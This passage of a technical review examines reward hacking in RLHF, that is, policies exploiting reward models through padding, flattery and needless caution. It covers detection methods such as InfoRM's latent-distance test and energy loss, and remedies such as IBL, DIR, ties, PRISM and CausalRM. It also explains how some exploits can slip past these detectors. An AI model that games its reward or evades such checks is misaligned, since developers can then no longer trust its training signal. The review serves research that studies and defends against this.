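| Long and detailed | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4.4 | 0.11 | No |
| Long with little detail | (2, −2) | 2.8 | 40 | 0.000000002 | Yes |
| Short and detailed | (−2, 2) | 2.8 | 40 | 0.000000002 | Yes |

All three answers are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but only two break the usual link between length and detail. One of these is padded and the other is concise, which many readers would prefer, but the test does not distinguish between them.

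The *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* (MOP) is the share of a policy's answers that the test flags, which is two thirds in this example. For the SFT model it should be about 1%, because the threshold sets that rate of false alarms. Miao and colleagues report that the MOP stays low early in reinforcement learning and then rises sharply under the standard reward model, as the CSI did.

On the one combination tested, Llama2-7B with AlpacaFarm prompts, Mahalanobis distance separated hacked answers from normal ones. Straight-line distance left the two groups heavily overlapping, and cosine distance was near zero for almost every answer. The CSI also uses straight-line distance, but it measures from cluster centers to the nearest SFT answer, so this result does not directly contradict the 2024 findings.

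Miao and colleagues also used the MOP to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B on a standard reward model. When GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the SFT model's, the policy stopped early did better than one trained to the end and one trained with a KL penalty. This is some of the best evidence for the MOP as a warning sign, because GPT-4's preferences do not depend on latent distance. A comparison with simpler rules, such as stopping at a fixed KL divergence, would show how much the latent space adds.

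### A penalty on latent distance

A developer can also use the distance to discourage outliers during training. *Information Bottleneck Latent regularization* (IBL) subtracts a multiple of it from each answer's reward:

r(answer) − γ · D(answer).

With γ = 0.1, the value Miao and colleagues recommend, the padded answer in the table loses 0.63 points and the long, detailed one loses 0.21. The policy benefits from padding only if the padded answer scores at least 0.42 points higher than the detailed one before these deductions.

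A policy that rewords an answer without changing its content can incur a large KL penalty, but it incurs no extra IBL penalty if the encoder gives the reworded answer the same latent vector. Miao and colleagues argue that the IBL penalty leaves the policy more room to improve than the KL penalty does.

The drawback of this freedom is that a policy can overproduce a kind of answer the SFT model already wrote. If reinforcement learning raises the share of flattering answers to some prompt from the SFT model's 30% to 90%, the KL divergence is at least 0.79 nats. The IBL penalty may hardly change, because each flattering answer resembles ones from the SFT model. Miao and colleagues call IBL a distribution-level penalty, but it compares each answer with the SFT distribution rather than comparing the two distributions, so a policy that always wrote an answer at the SFT mean would incur no penalty.

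IBL also pools the SFT answers to all prompts into a single mean and covariance, so an answer that is unusual for its prompt can still be ordinary overall. For example, a refusal of a harmless request might resemble the SFT model's refusals of dangerous ones, unless the encoder represents the mismatch between the refusal and the request.

IBL adds little computation because InfoRM already produces the latent vector when it scores the answer, whereas a KL penalty also requires running the SFT model on every answer.

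### The link to pessimistic reinforcement learning

Miao and colleagues describe IBL as theoretically equivalent to *pessimistic reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy on the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. Their proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the latent coordinates, θ · s. The preference data determine the weights θ only approximately. Comparisons reveal a lot about the weight on a direction in which the training answers varied widely, and little about one in which they hardly varied. The lowest plausible reward is then

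θ̂ · s − c · √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s),

where θ̂ is the best estimate of the weights and c reflects the remaining uncertainty. Measuring s from the SFT mean turns the second term into c times the Mahalanobis distance.

InfoRM meets these assumptions only loosely. Its decoder is a nonlinear network, not a weighted sum. The proof also assumes that the SFT model generated the answers in the preference data, but the Anthropic data contains answers from Anthropic's own models. The proof treats the two answers in a pair as independent, although they share a prompt. If much of the variation in S comes from the prompt, comparisons give less information about the weights than the SFT covariance suggests.

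Pessimism about a policy means choosing a single worst-case set of weights for all its answers, which would penalize the distance of their average latent vector. The proof also changes this objective by moving the minimum inside the average, which gives each answer its own worst case. The two penalties are not equal in general, and IBL is the stricter one. If half of a policy's answers lie far out on one side and half equally far out on the other, their average does not move, but IBL penalizes every answer.

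More fundamentally, the theory covers uncertainty about the weights but not errors in the features, because it assumes that some weighted sum of the latent coordinates gives the correct reward. In the earlier example where the network measured correctness poorly, the bottleneck could keep length and drop most of the information about correctness. No choice of weights would then recover the correct reward, and more data would only reduce the uncertainty about the weight on length. The proof gives a reason the penalty might work, but it doesn't guarantee that the penalty works for InfoRM as trained.

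### Gains over InfoRM alone and with a KL penalty

GPT-4's comparisons show that IBL helps mainly on safety prompts. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM with IBL won and lost against InfoRM without any penalty.

| Language model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 28.6 / 27.6 | 41.3 / 18.1 |
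| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 30.7 / 23.5 | 45.4 / 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 36.4 / 18.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 25.7 / 21.8 | 42.2 / 17.1 |

The margins range from 15 to 26 points on the two safety sets and from 1 to 13 on the other two, where several are small enough to be due to chance. This fits the earlier finding that InfoRM alone left some hacking on safety prompts. The margin on harmlessness was only 9 points when training used two helpfulness prompts for every safety prompt, which lowers the risk of hacking.

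Against InfoRM with a KL penalty, IBL showed the reverse pattern, winning easily on helpfulness but only narrowly on harmlessness. Its lead on PKU-SafeRLHF was 4 to 12 points. The KL penalty apparently brought most of the same benefit on safety prompts but made the policies much less helpful, which IBL avoided. Miao and colleagues chose the strength of the KL penalty from eight values, so a badly chosen setting is unlikely to explain the result. With IBL added, InfoRM also won the four safety comparisons that it had lost on its own to a standard reward model with a KL penalty.

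The MOP stayed low when Miao and colleagues trained with IBL, but this is weak evidence that hacking decreased. IBL rewards the policy for reducing the same distance that the MOP measures, so the MOP would fall even if the policy had learned to exploit the reward with answers closer to the SFT answers. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence because they do not use the latent space.

### Does a large distance mean that an answer is hacked?

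InfoRM computes its score from the compressed representation S alone, so a policy can earn a higher score only by changing S. Both real improvements and exploits do this, so a large distance from the SFT answers in S doesn't show whether an answer is better.

Experiments on images show the same ambiguity. In *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) trained a bottlenecked classifier on pictures of clothing. They measured how unusual each picture was by its *rate*, the KL penalty on the encoder's output. The table shows how well the rate and the entropy of the classifier's prediction each separated different kinds of picture. Each figure is the chance that a picture of the kind being detected scores higher than an ordinary or correctly classified one, so guessing would give 50%.

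| Task | Rate | Entropy of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Detect handwritten digits among clothes | 92.7% | 83.2% |
| Detect clothes turned upside down | 89.7% | 86.4% |
| Detect misclassified clothes | 84.7% | 91.2% |

The rate was better at finding unusual inputs but worse at finding mistakes. The classifier correctly labelled some of the pictures with the highest rates, such as two that each contained two pairs of pants. It was also certain about a handbag with an unusually long handle, but undecided between two kinds of clothing for some pictures with low rates. An ordinary network with a simple adjustment to its confidence detected upside-down clothes slightly better than the rate did (92.1%), so a bottleneck may not be necessary for this kind of warning.

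The opposite error, missing an exploit because its answers resemble ordinary ones, is harder to notice. The flattery example above would hardly affect the MOP, because the test is applied to each answer separately and cannot detect a change in how often each kind occurs. Comparing the two models' average latent vectors could reveal such a change.

A moderate exploit can also go undetected when there are many coordinates. With 128 coordinates, an ordinary answer has a D² of about 128, and the test flags values above about 168. If a policy shifts all its answers by three standard deviations along one direction, the average D² rises only to 137. The share of flagged answers rises from 1% to about 4%, although nearly every answer now has far more of the exploited feature than usual.

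### How the labels and the preparation of the data affect the result

The distance matches GPT-4's labels, but GPT-4's labelling instructions cover only repetition, needless caution and departures from the question. Answers with these faults differ greatly from normal ones, so almost any good measure of unusualness might find them. GPT-4 would probably label a flattering answer as normal, and if that answer lay close to the SFT answers, it would appear in the plots as a success for the test, even if it exploited the reward.

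Beigi and colleagues found an overlap between exploits of length and of sycophancy, which gives some reason to expect the method to extend to other exploits. But their detector learned from known examples rather than relying on distance to ordinary answers.

Miao and colleagues also apply a mapping to the latent vectors before testing them. The mapping preserves local structure and, by their account, makes hacked answers easier to distinguish. The separation therefore depends on both the latent space and the mapping. If they chose the mapping because it separated the labelled answers, new kinds of hacking may stand out less.

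They also filter the reference data, keeping only vectors within a region of high probability so that the distribution is closer to normal. Removing extreme answers makes the SFT answers look less varied than they are, so the test flags too many answers. In the two-coordinate example, estimating the covariance from the innermost 90% of SFT answers would raise the false alarm rate from 1% to about 3%. This could not cause a sudden rise in flagged answers during training, because the reference stays fixed, but the threshold no longer gives the stated false alarm rate.

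Miao and colleagues show mainly in plots that distance matches the labels. Error rates would be more informative, because even a good test can raise many false alarms when hacking is rare. For example, if 5% of answers are hacked, and the test flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, about half of the flagged answers are normal.

The 15 datasets include questions with false premises, multilingual questions, everyday physical reasoning and safety prompts, so the pattern is not limited to the prompts used in training. But the same judge applies the same three criteria for hacking to every dataset, and for each language model the results may all come from one trained policy and one InfoRM model. Testing the method on policies deliberately trained to flatter, or to argue convincingly for wrong answers, would show whether it detects exploits that people tend to miss.

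### A signal from inside the policy

In January 2025, much of the same group proposed a warning sign that does not require a bottlenecked reward model. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* defines the *energy* of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. The *energy loss* is the energy entering the policy's final layer minus the energy leaving it, averaged over the tokens of an answer. It rose during reinforcement learning in all the language models tested, and rose most for answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked.

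The paper partly explains this by arguing that, under certain assumptions, a higher energy loss reduces the maximum mutual information between prompt and answer, which limits how relevant the answer can be. Reducing this maximum does not prove that a particular answer is less relevant. The labels also follow the same three criteria as in the InfoRM papers, so agreement between the two signals does not independently confirm either.

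The associated training method, EPPO, penalizes the policy in proportion to the absolute difference between its energy loss and the SFT model's on the same prompt, so unlike IBL it has a separate reference for each prompt. With Llama3-8B, adding this penalty to InfoRM beat InfoRM alone by 46% to 17% on helpfulness and 60% to 15% on harmlessness. The corresponding results for IBL were 25.8% to 20.8% and 43.6% to 17.9%. These figures come from separate experiments, and the comparison tables in the October extension do not include EPPO. A direct comparison would show whether penalizing distance in InfoRM's latent space has any advantage over penalizing a signal measured in the policy itself.

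## What do other remedies use that a bottleneck lacks?

Other remedies use information that the preference labels do not contain. Developers can name an unwanted feature and measure it, add training pairs in which the feature is not correlated with quality, or make assumptions about how quality and spurious features differ. An information bottleneck relies only on the labels to determine which features to keep, so it may keep response length if length predicts the labels well.

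### Penalizing a named feature

ODIN, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, was an early remedy for length bias. Its reward model outputs a quality score and a length score. During training, the two scores together predict the annotators' choices, while extra loss terms push the length score to correlate with length and the quality score to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score. Li et al. object that ODIN and similar methods capture only linear correlation. If a reward model preferred medium-length answers to both short and long ones, its scores could have zero linear correlation with length and still depend heavily on it.

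Their own method, DIR, uses mutual information, which also covers nonlinear relations. Let V be the reward model's verdict on a pair and b the named feature, such as which answer is longer. DIR maximises

I(V; prompt and answers) − λ · I(V; b).

The first term becomes the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A bottleneck penalizes all information about the answers, while DIR penalizes only information about b.

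To estimate the second term, Li et al. train a small classifier to predict b from the difference between the two answers' hidden states. The estimate is the average log-probability the classifier gives the correct b, minus the average it gives values of b taken from across the batch. If both values are equally common and the classifier always gives the correct one a probability of 90%, the estimate is ln 0.9 − ½(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1), or 1.10 nats. A yes-or-no feature can carry at most 0.69 nats, so the estimate is a loose upper bound, and it is valid only if the classifier is good enough. If the hidden states encode length in a form the classifier does not detect, the penalty does not account for it.

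Taken literally, the objective also penalizes accurate rankings. In the earlier example of correctness and length, the longer answer is more correct in 80% of pairs. A verdict that carries no information about length must favor the longer answer exactly half the time, so even a perfect judge of correctness would have to rank 30% of pairs wrongly to satisfy the objective.

The implementation avoids most of this problem. It always puts the preferred answer first, so b records whether it is longer than the other answer. The reward model then has to perform about equally well whether the preferred answer is longer or shorter. If the labels contain no mistakes, a model that judges correctness perfectly meets this requirement, and a model that scores only length fails it completely.

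This can work well when the feature is easy to define, as a test on formatting shows. Li et al. added misleading pairs to about 71,600 ordinary ones, so that 0.7% of the training pairs favored a bold version of an otherwise identical answer and 1.4% favored a version with a list. A standard reward model trained on this data chose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With DIR, the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal 50%. Accuracy on RewardBench rose in three categories but fell from 98.3% to 93.0% in the fourth.

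The results for length are less clear. DIR reduced the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench only from 0.53 to 0.47. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with DIR averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.3% with an existing Skywork reward model and 62.8% with InfoRM. Three of the nine benchmarks account for almost 90% of the gain over Skywork.

All these methods depend on how developers measure the feature. In DIR's sycophancy test, a sycophantic answer is one that begins "Yes, you are right." A reward model could learn to ignore that phrase and still favor flattery that is worded differently.

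### Changing the training pairs

RRM, a method by Liu and colleagues (2024), creates extra training pairs by reusing answers to other prompts. For the student who asks how to write to a professor, one new pair might contain the courteous letter and a bread recipe, with the letter labeled the winner. Another might contain two recipes and be labeled a tie. The recipe is as likely to be longer as shorter, so length does not help predict these labels. Liu and colleagues report that RRM raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B from 80.6% to 84.2%.

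RRM creates new training pairs by shuffling answers between prompts, but these pairs may be so easy to rank that they don't remove the reward model's preference for length. If a pair contains a letter and a recipe, the model can rank them by topic alone, and it could learn to reward length only among answers that are on topic. Yang and colleagues say RRM targets context-free artifacts, which are features that do not depend on the prompt. Agreement with the user does depend on the prompt, so the shuffled pairs do little to train the reward model to ignore it.

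The causal-rubric method of Srivastava and colleagues produces more closely matched pairs of answers. A language model lists the attributes that should matter for a prompt, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The method also adds pairs that differ mainly in spurious attributes and labels them as ties. Developers do not have to list the spurious attributes, because the rewrites target only the attributes that matter. The paper reports average accuracy on RewardBench up to 5.4% higher than standard baselines.

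This method replaces part of the annotators' judgment with a language model's. If that model treats a confident tone as a sign of expertise, the reward model will learn to reward that tone. Rewriting an answer to add a fact also usually makes it longer, so the new pairs may strengthen the link between length and quality that they are meant to weaken.

Thornley and colleagues, and Moya and colleagues in *Selective Tie Learning*, propose ties as a remedy in their own right. One way to write the loss for a tie with a score gap of d is

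−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. In the correctness-and-length example with a 70% accurate reading, the best-fitting reward model gave 0.98 points for length, so its loss on a tie between a short answer and a padded one would be 0.81. Training can reduce that loss only by giving length less weight.

How much ties help depends on whether the two answers look equally good to the network. The table shows the best-fitting points after developers add one tie for every existing pair. Each tie contains two equally correct answers of different lengths.

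| Added ties | Points for being longer | Points for seeming more correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| The network sees both answers as equally correct | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| The network wrongly sees a difference in correctness | 0.47 | 0.28 |

In the second row, the network now gives its estimate of correctness more weight than length. In the third, the ties reduce the weight on that estimate as well as on length, and length still decides every case where the two conflict. Ties between an answer and a lightly edited copy are therefore safer than ties between two independently written answers.

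Someone also has to decide which pairs are ties. For flattery, developers would have to label the ties themselves, because annotators would again prefer the flattering answer. For a feature like apparent success, they would need to recognize that two pieces of work are equally good even when one looks more successful, which may be hard for the tasks where it matters most.

### Requiring the reward not to vary

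*Causal rewards*, a method by Wang and colleagues (2025), compares groups of answers instead of individual pairs. Developers group answers by a named feature, such as length, and penalize the reward model for representing the groups differently. They measure the difference with *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance between two sets of samples. Li et al. consider this too restrictive. If longer answers really are better on average, a good reward model should represent short and long answers differently, but the penalty discourages this.

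*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) presents PRISM as a way to correct several shortcuts at once, but the method still needs a list of features. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. PRISM changes the loss in two ways. It penalizes the squared correlation between the reward and each feature within a batch, and it slightly raises the target score gap when the two answers have similar features, because a shortcut cannot then explain the label.

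The second change is small. At its highest setting, it requires an extra score gap of 0.1, which increases the gradient from 0.27 to 0.29 for a pair with a gap of 1. Most of PRISM's effect on shortcuts therefore probably comes from the correlation penalty, which has the same weakness as ODIN's. The choice of features is also odd, because penalizing correlation with helpfulness discourages the reward model from rewarding something that most developers want.

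On RewardBench, PRISM with Llama 3 8B reached 87.8%, compared with 83.6% for a standard reward model and 87.0% for the best competing method. On RM-Bench, its reward had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But on the hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, it ranked only 46.9% correctly. Another 8-billion-parameter model, trained on different data, reached 53.0%. So a reward can be almost uncorrelated with these features over all answers and still rank pairs worse than chance when style and quality conflict.

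Ye and colleagues also prove a limit on how far PRISM's loss can exceed the best achievable loss. They treat shortcuts as reversible transformations of an answer and assume that the reward function belongs to a restricted class built from the chosen features. Fine-tuning a language model does not guarantee either condition. The theorem also cannot show that the chosen features are the ones that matter.

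### Dividing the representation

*Factored* reward models try to store quality and spurious features in separate parts of the representation. CausalRM, by Yang and colleagues, extends InfoRM in this way and needs no list of features. An encoder produces two noisy vectors from the language model's hidden state, a causal one and a non-causal one, and the score depends only on the causal vector. Four further terms shape the division:

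- a KL penalty on the causal vector, which is InfoRM's bottleneck
- a KL penalty on the non-causal vector
- a reconstruction term, which requires the two vectors together to reproduce the hidden state
- an adversary, a small network that tries to predict the annotators' choices from the non-causal vector.

The encoder trains against the adversary through *gradient reversal*, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradients before they reach the encoder. This strips the non-causal vector of any information that helps predict the labels.

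That rule does not separate quality from a label-correlated feature. Length predicts the labels, so an adversary would use it, and training would remove it from the non-causal vector. The reconstruction term still requires one of the vectors to represent length, so the causal vector would have to. CausalRM can put features unrelated to the labels in the non-causal vector, but its training objective contains no information about which predictive features are real causes.

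Bottlenecks did better in experiments than this argument suggests. In one, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When only one answer had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test pairs, the phrase appeared at random. Compared with versions trained on unaltered data, average accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. InfoRM and CausalRM, which both use a bottleneck, therefore relied much less on the phrase than the standard model did, although nothing in their objectives identifies it as spurious.

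The mathematics results are harder to reconcile with InfoRM's record elsewhere. Policies trained with CausalRM answered 74.0% of the main test problems correctly, compared with 67.8% for a standard reward model. InfoRM's policy scored 48.0%, down from 66.9% for the SFT model it started from. These are averages over three runs, so one unlucky run cannot explain the drop. CausalRM has the same kind of bottleneck, but its policies did not get worse, so either its additional terms prevented the failure or the InfoRM baseline had unsuitable settings for this task.

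### What the identifiability guarantees assume

A feature is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it. Ng and colleagues prove two identifiability guarantees for *subspaces*. Under these guarantees, the learned vector contains exactly the information in the real factors, though it may encode them differently.

The first guarantee, which relies on a measured stand-in for the spurious feature, makes three main assumptions:

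- Hidden factors generate the text through an invertible function, so the text determines every factor.
- The stand-in takes at least two values, and changing it changes the probability of every event that depends on the spurious factors.
- The learned model reproduces the joint distribution of text and stand-in exactly.

The theorem allows the hidden factors to influence one another, but it defines the real factors as those statistically independent of the stand-in, which excludes much of what people care about. In the correctness-and-length example, correctness is not independent of length, so it counts as spurious, and a reward model that met all the assumptions would discard it. The guarantee therefore suits a phrase inserted at random better than a feature that accompanies good work.

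The second guarantee uses differences between annotators instead of a stand-in. Besides the earlier assumptions, it requires the annotators' weightings of the factors to vary in as many independent directions as there are factors, so 128 hidden factors require at least 128 different weightings. Most preference datasets do not even record which annotator made each choice.

Ng and colleagues tested CARD, a method based on the first guarantee. It uses a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses a text into a noisy vector and reconstructs the text from it. The loss includes a KL term like the bottleneck's, but its reconstruction term favors keeping information about the text whether or not that information predicts a label. Another term pushes the supposedly real part of the vector to be independent of the stand-in. The reward model then learns from that part alone.

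The sycophancy experiment added an agreeing phrase that usually appeared with correct answers in training, then varied how often the two appeared together in testing. The concept bias experiment used shoe reviews in which the positive ones mentioned color and the negative ones mentioned size. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across the test conditions.

| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concept bias |
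|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47% | 31% |
| Causal rewards | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

Dividing the vector may explain only a small part of CARD's advantage. On concept bias, the standard reward model reached 31%, a model trained on the whole vector, including its spurious part, reached 55%, and one trained on the real part alone reached 60%. Discarding the spurious part also reduced a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15. The experiments use BERT and GPT-2, which are small by current standards, and do not train a policy on the rewards.

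### Can correcting one bias strengthen another?

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that removing one feature from a reward can redirect the policy to others. To see how, suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed across the SFT model's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of either. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the ideal policy raises the average of each feature by the points given for that feature plus the correlation times the points given for the other.

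| Correlation of length and confidence | Rise in confidence before correction | Rise in confidence after removing the reward for length |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

If hedging makes answers longer, length and confidence are negatively correlated. The reward for length was then limiting the rise in confidence, so removing it doubles that rise even though the reward for confidence has not changed. If the correlation is positive, removing the reward for length reduces both features.

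The result of a correction therefore depends on the policy's answers, which a benchmark of fixed answers does not contain. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this by constructing four starting policies for the same reward model, correction and benchmark. In the first case, the correction succeeds. In the second, it succeeds but also shifts a second spurious feature. In the third, it shifts the second feature without improving true quality, and in the fourth, it lowers true quality without shifting that feature. Every benchmark score is identical in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes the true reward of each answer. Developers can distinguish the cases by comparing the policy's answers before and after the correction, if they measure true quality and every spurious feature of concern. The theorem does not show how common such cases are.

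The paper also reports a training experiment with Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four policies at each setting. From the lowest to the highest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The policies' expressed confidence in their answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while their accuracy on TriviaQA's open-ended questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

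The experiment does not fully establish why confidence rose. The policy may have optimized more strongly for the reward model's bias toward confidence, as the paper proposes. But a per-token penalty also lowers the reward for including hedges and supporting facts, which could make answers shorter, more confident and less accurate even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's score.

A correction can also fail on the feature it targets. The researchers re-tested a published method that adjusts scores for length after training. Over all answers in AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest reward models now penalized length, and for three of them this effect was stronger than the effect of length before the correction. The paper surveys 30 published remedies, none of which was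 reported with the evidence needed to show that it removed a bias instead of moving it.

One remedy is to correct for several spurious features at once. In one experiment, Li et al. added a phrase expressing agreement to 40% of the training data, mostly to preferred answers, and penalized length, sycophancy or both.

| Features penalized | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy when the rejected answer flatters |
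|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 82.6% |
| Length | 0.42 | not reported |
| Sycophancy | not reported | 88.6% |
| Both | 0.44 | 84.4% |

Penalizing both features improved on the standard reward model in both respects, but adding the length penalty removed most of the gain on sycophancy. When the phrase appeared in 80% of the data, adding the length penalty reduced the gain by only 1.1 points. These tests use fixed answers, so they do not show how a policy would behave with either reward model.

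### Does this favor methods that name no feature?

One advantage of a bottleneck is that it can weaken features developers have not thought of, rather than only a chosen feature such as length or confidence. The phrase test by Yang and colleagues supports this, as does the corresponding test by Li et al. In the latter, without any information about the phrase, InfoRM raised accuracy on flattering rejected answers by 4.6 points, compared with 6 for DIR.

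But a bottleneck also changes the balance between features. In the earlier example, when the network measured correctness poorly, compression dropped that measurement and slightly increased the reward for length, replacing a real feature with a spurious one. The policy will exploit whichever errors remain in the compressed representation, and the calculation with length and confidence applies to those errors too.

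When a method doesn't target a named feature, developers also have no particular feature to check afterwards. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained policy's answers, with two or more different starting policies. Developers who use a bottleneck need such a list as much as those who use DIR. The argument therefore weakens the case for correcting a single feature, but it doesn't show that compression is safer.

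### Combining the methods

Several of these remedies act on different parts of training and could work together. DIR's penalty could apply to InfoRM's latent vectors:

−log σ(g(s₁) − g(s₂)) + β · (KL₁ + KL₂) + λ · I(s₁ − s₂; b).

The KL terms would discourage all unnecessary information, while the last term would target a label-correlated or annotator-driven feature that the labels favor. In their main experiments, Li et al. compare DIR with InfoRM rather than combining the two. They do combine DIR with DPO, and on a set of difficult user requests, Llama 3.1's win rate against the original model rose from 44.1% with DPO alone to 49.1% with both, with slightly shorter answers.

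CausalRM is the clearest tested example of combining a bottleneck with another remedy, and it outperformed InfoRM in most of the reported comparisons. It adds structure but no outside information about which features are spurious, so it is not a test of the most promising kind of combination, which would include such information. Ahuja and colleagues combined a bottleneck with invariance across environments, but they tested it on images and synthetic data, where the combination sometimes did worse than the bottleneck alone.

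Rewritten answers, shuffled answers and ties change only the data, so developers could use them with InfoRM by adding the new pairs and, for ties, the symmetric loss. The main experiments discussed here don't include this combination. The two remedies could reinforce each other. In the correctness-and-length example, adding one tie for every existing pair cuts the information that length gives about the label from 0.17 bits to 0.04, which makes a bottleneck more likely to drop length. But it also halves the information that correctness gives, from 0.53 bits to 0.27, so a β that suited the original data could be too high for the new mixture.
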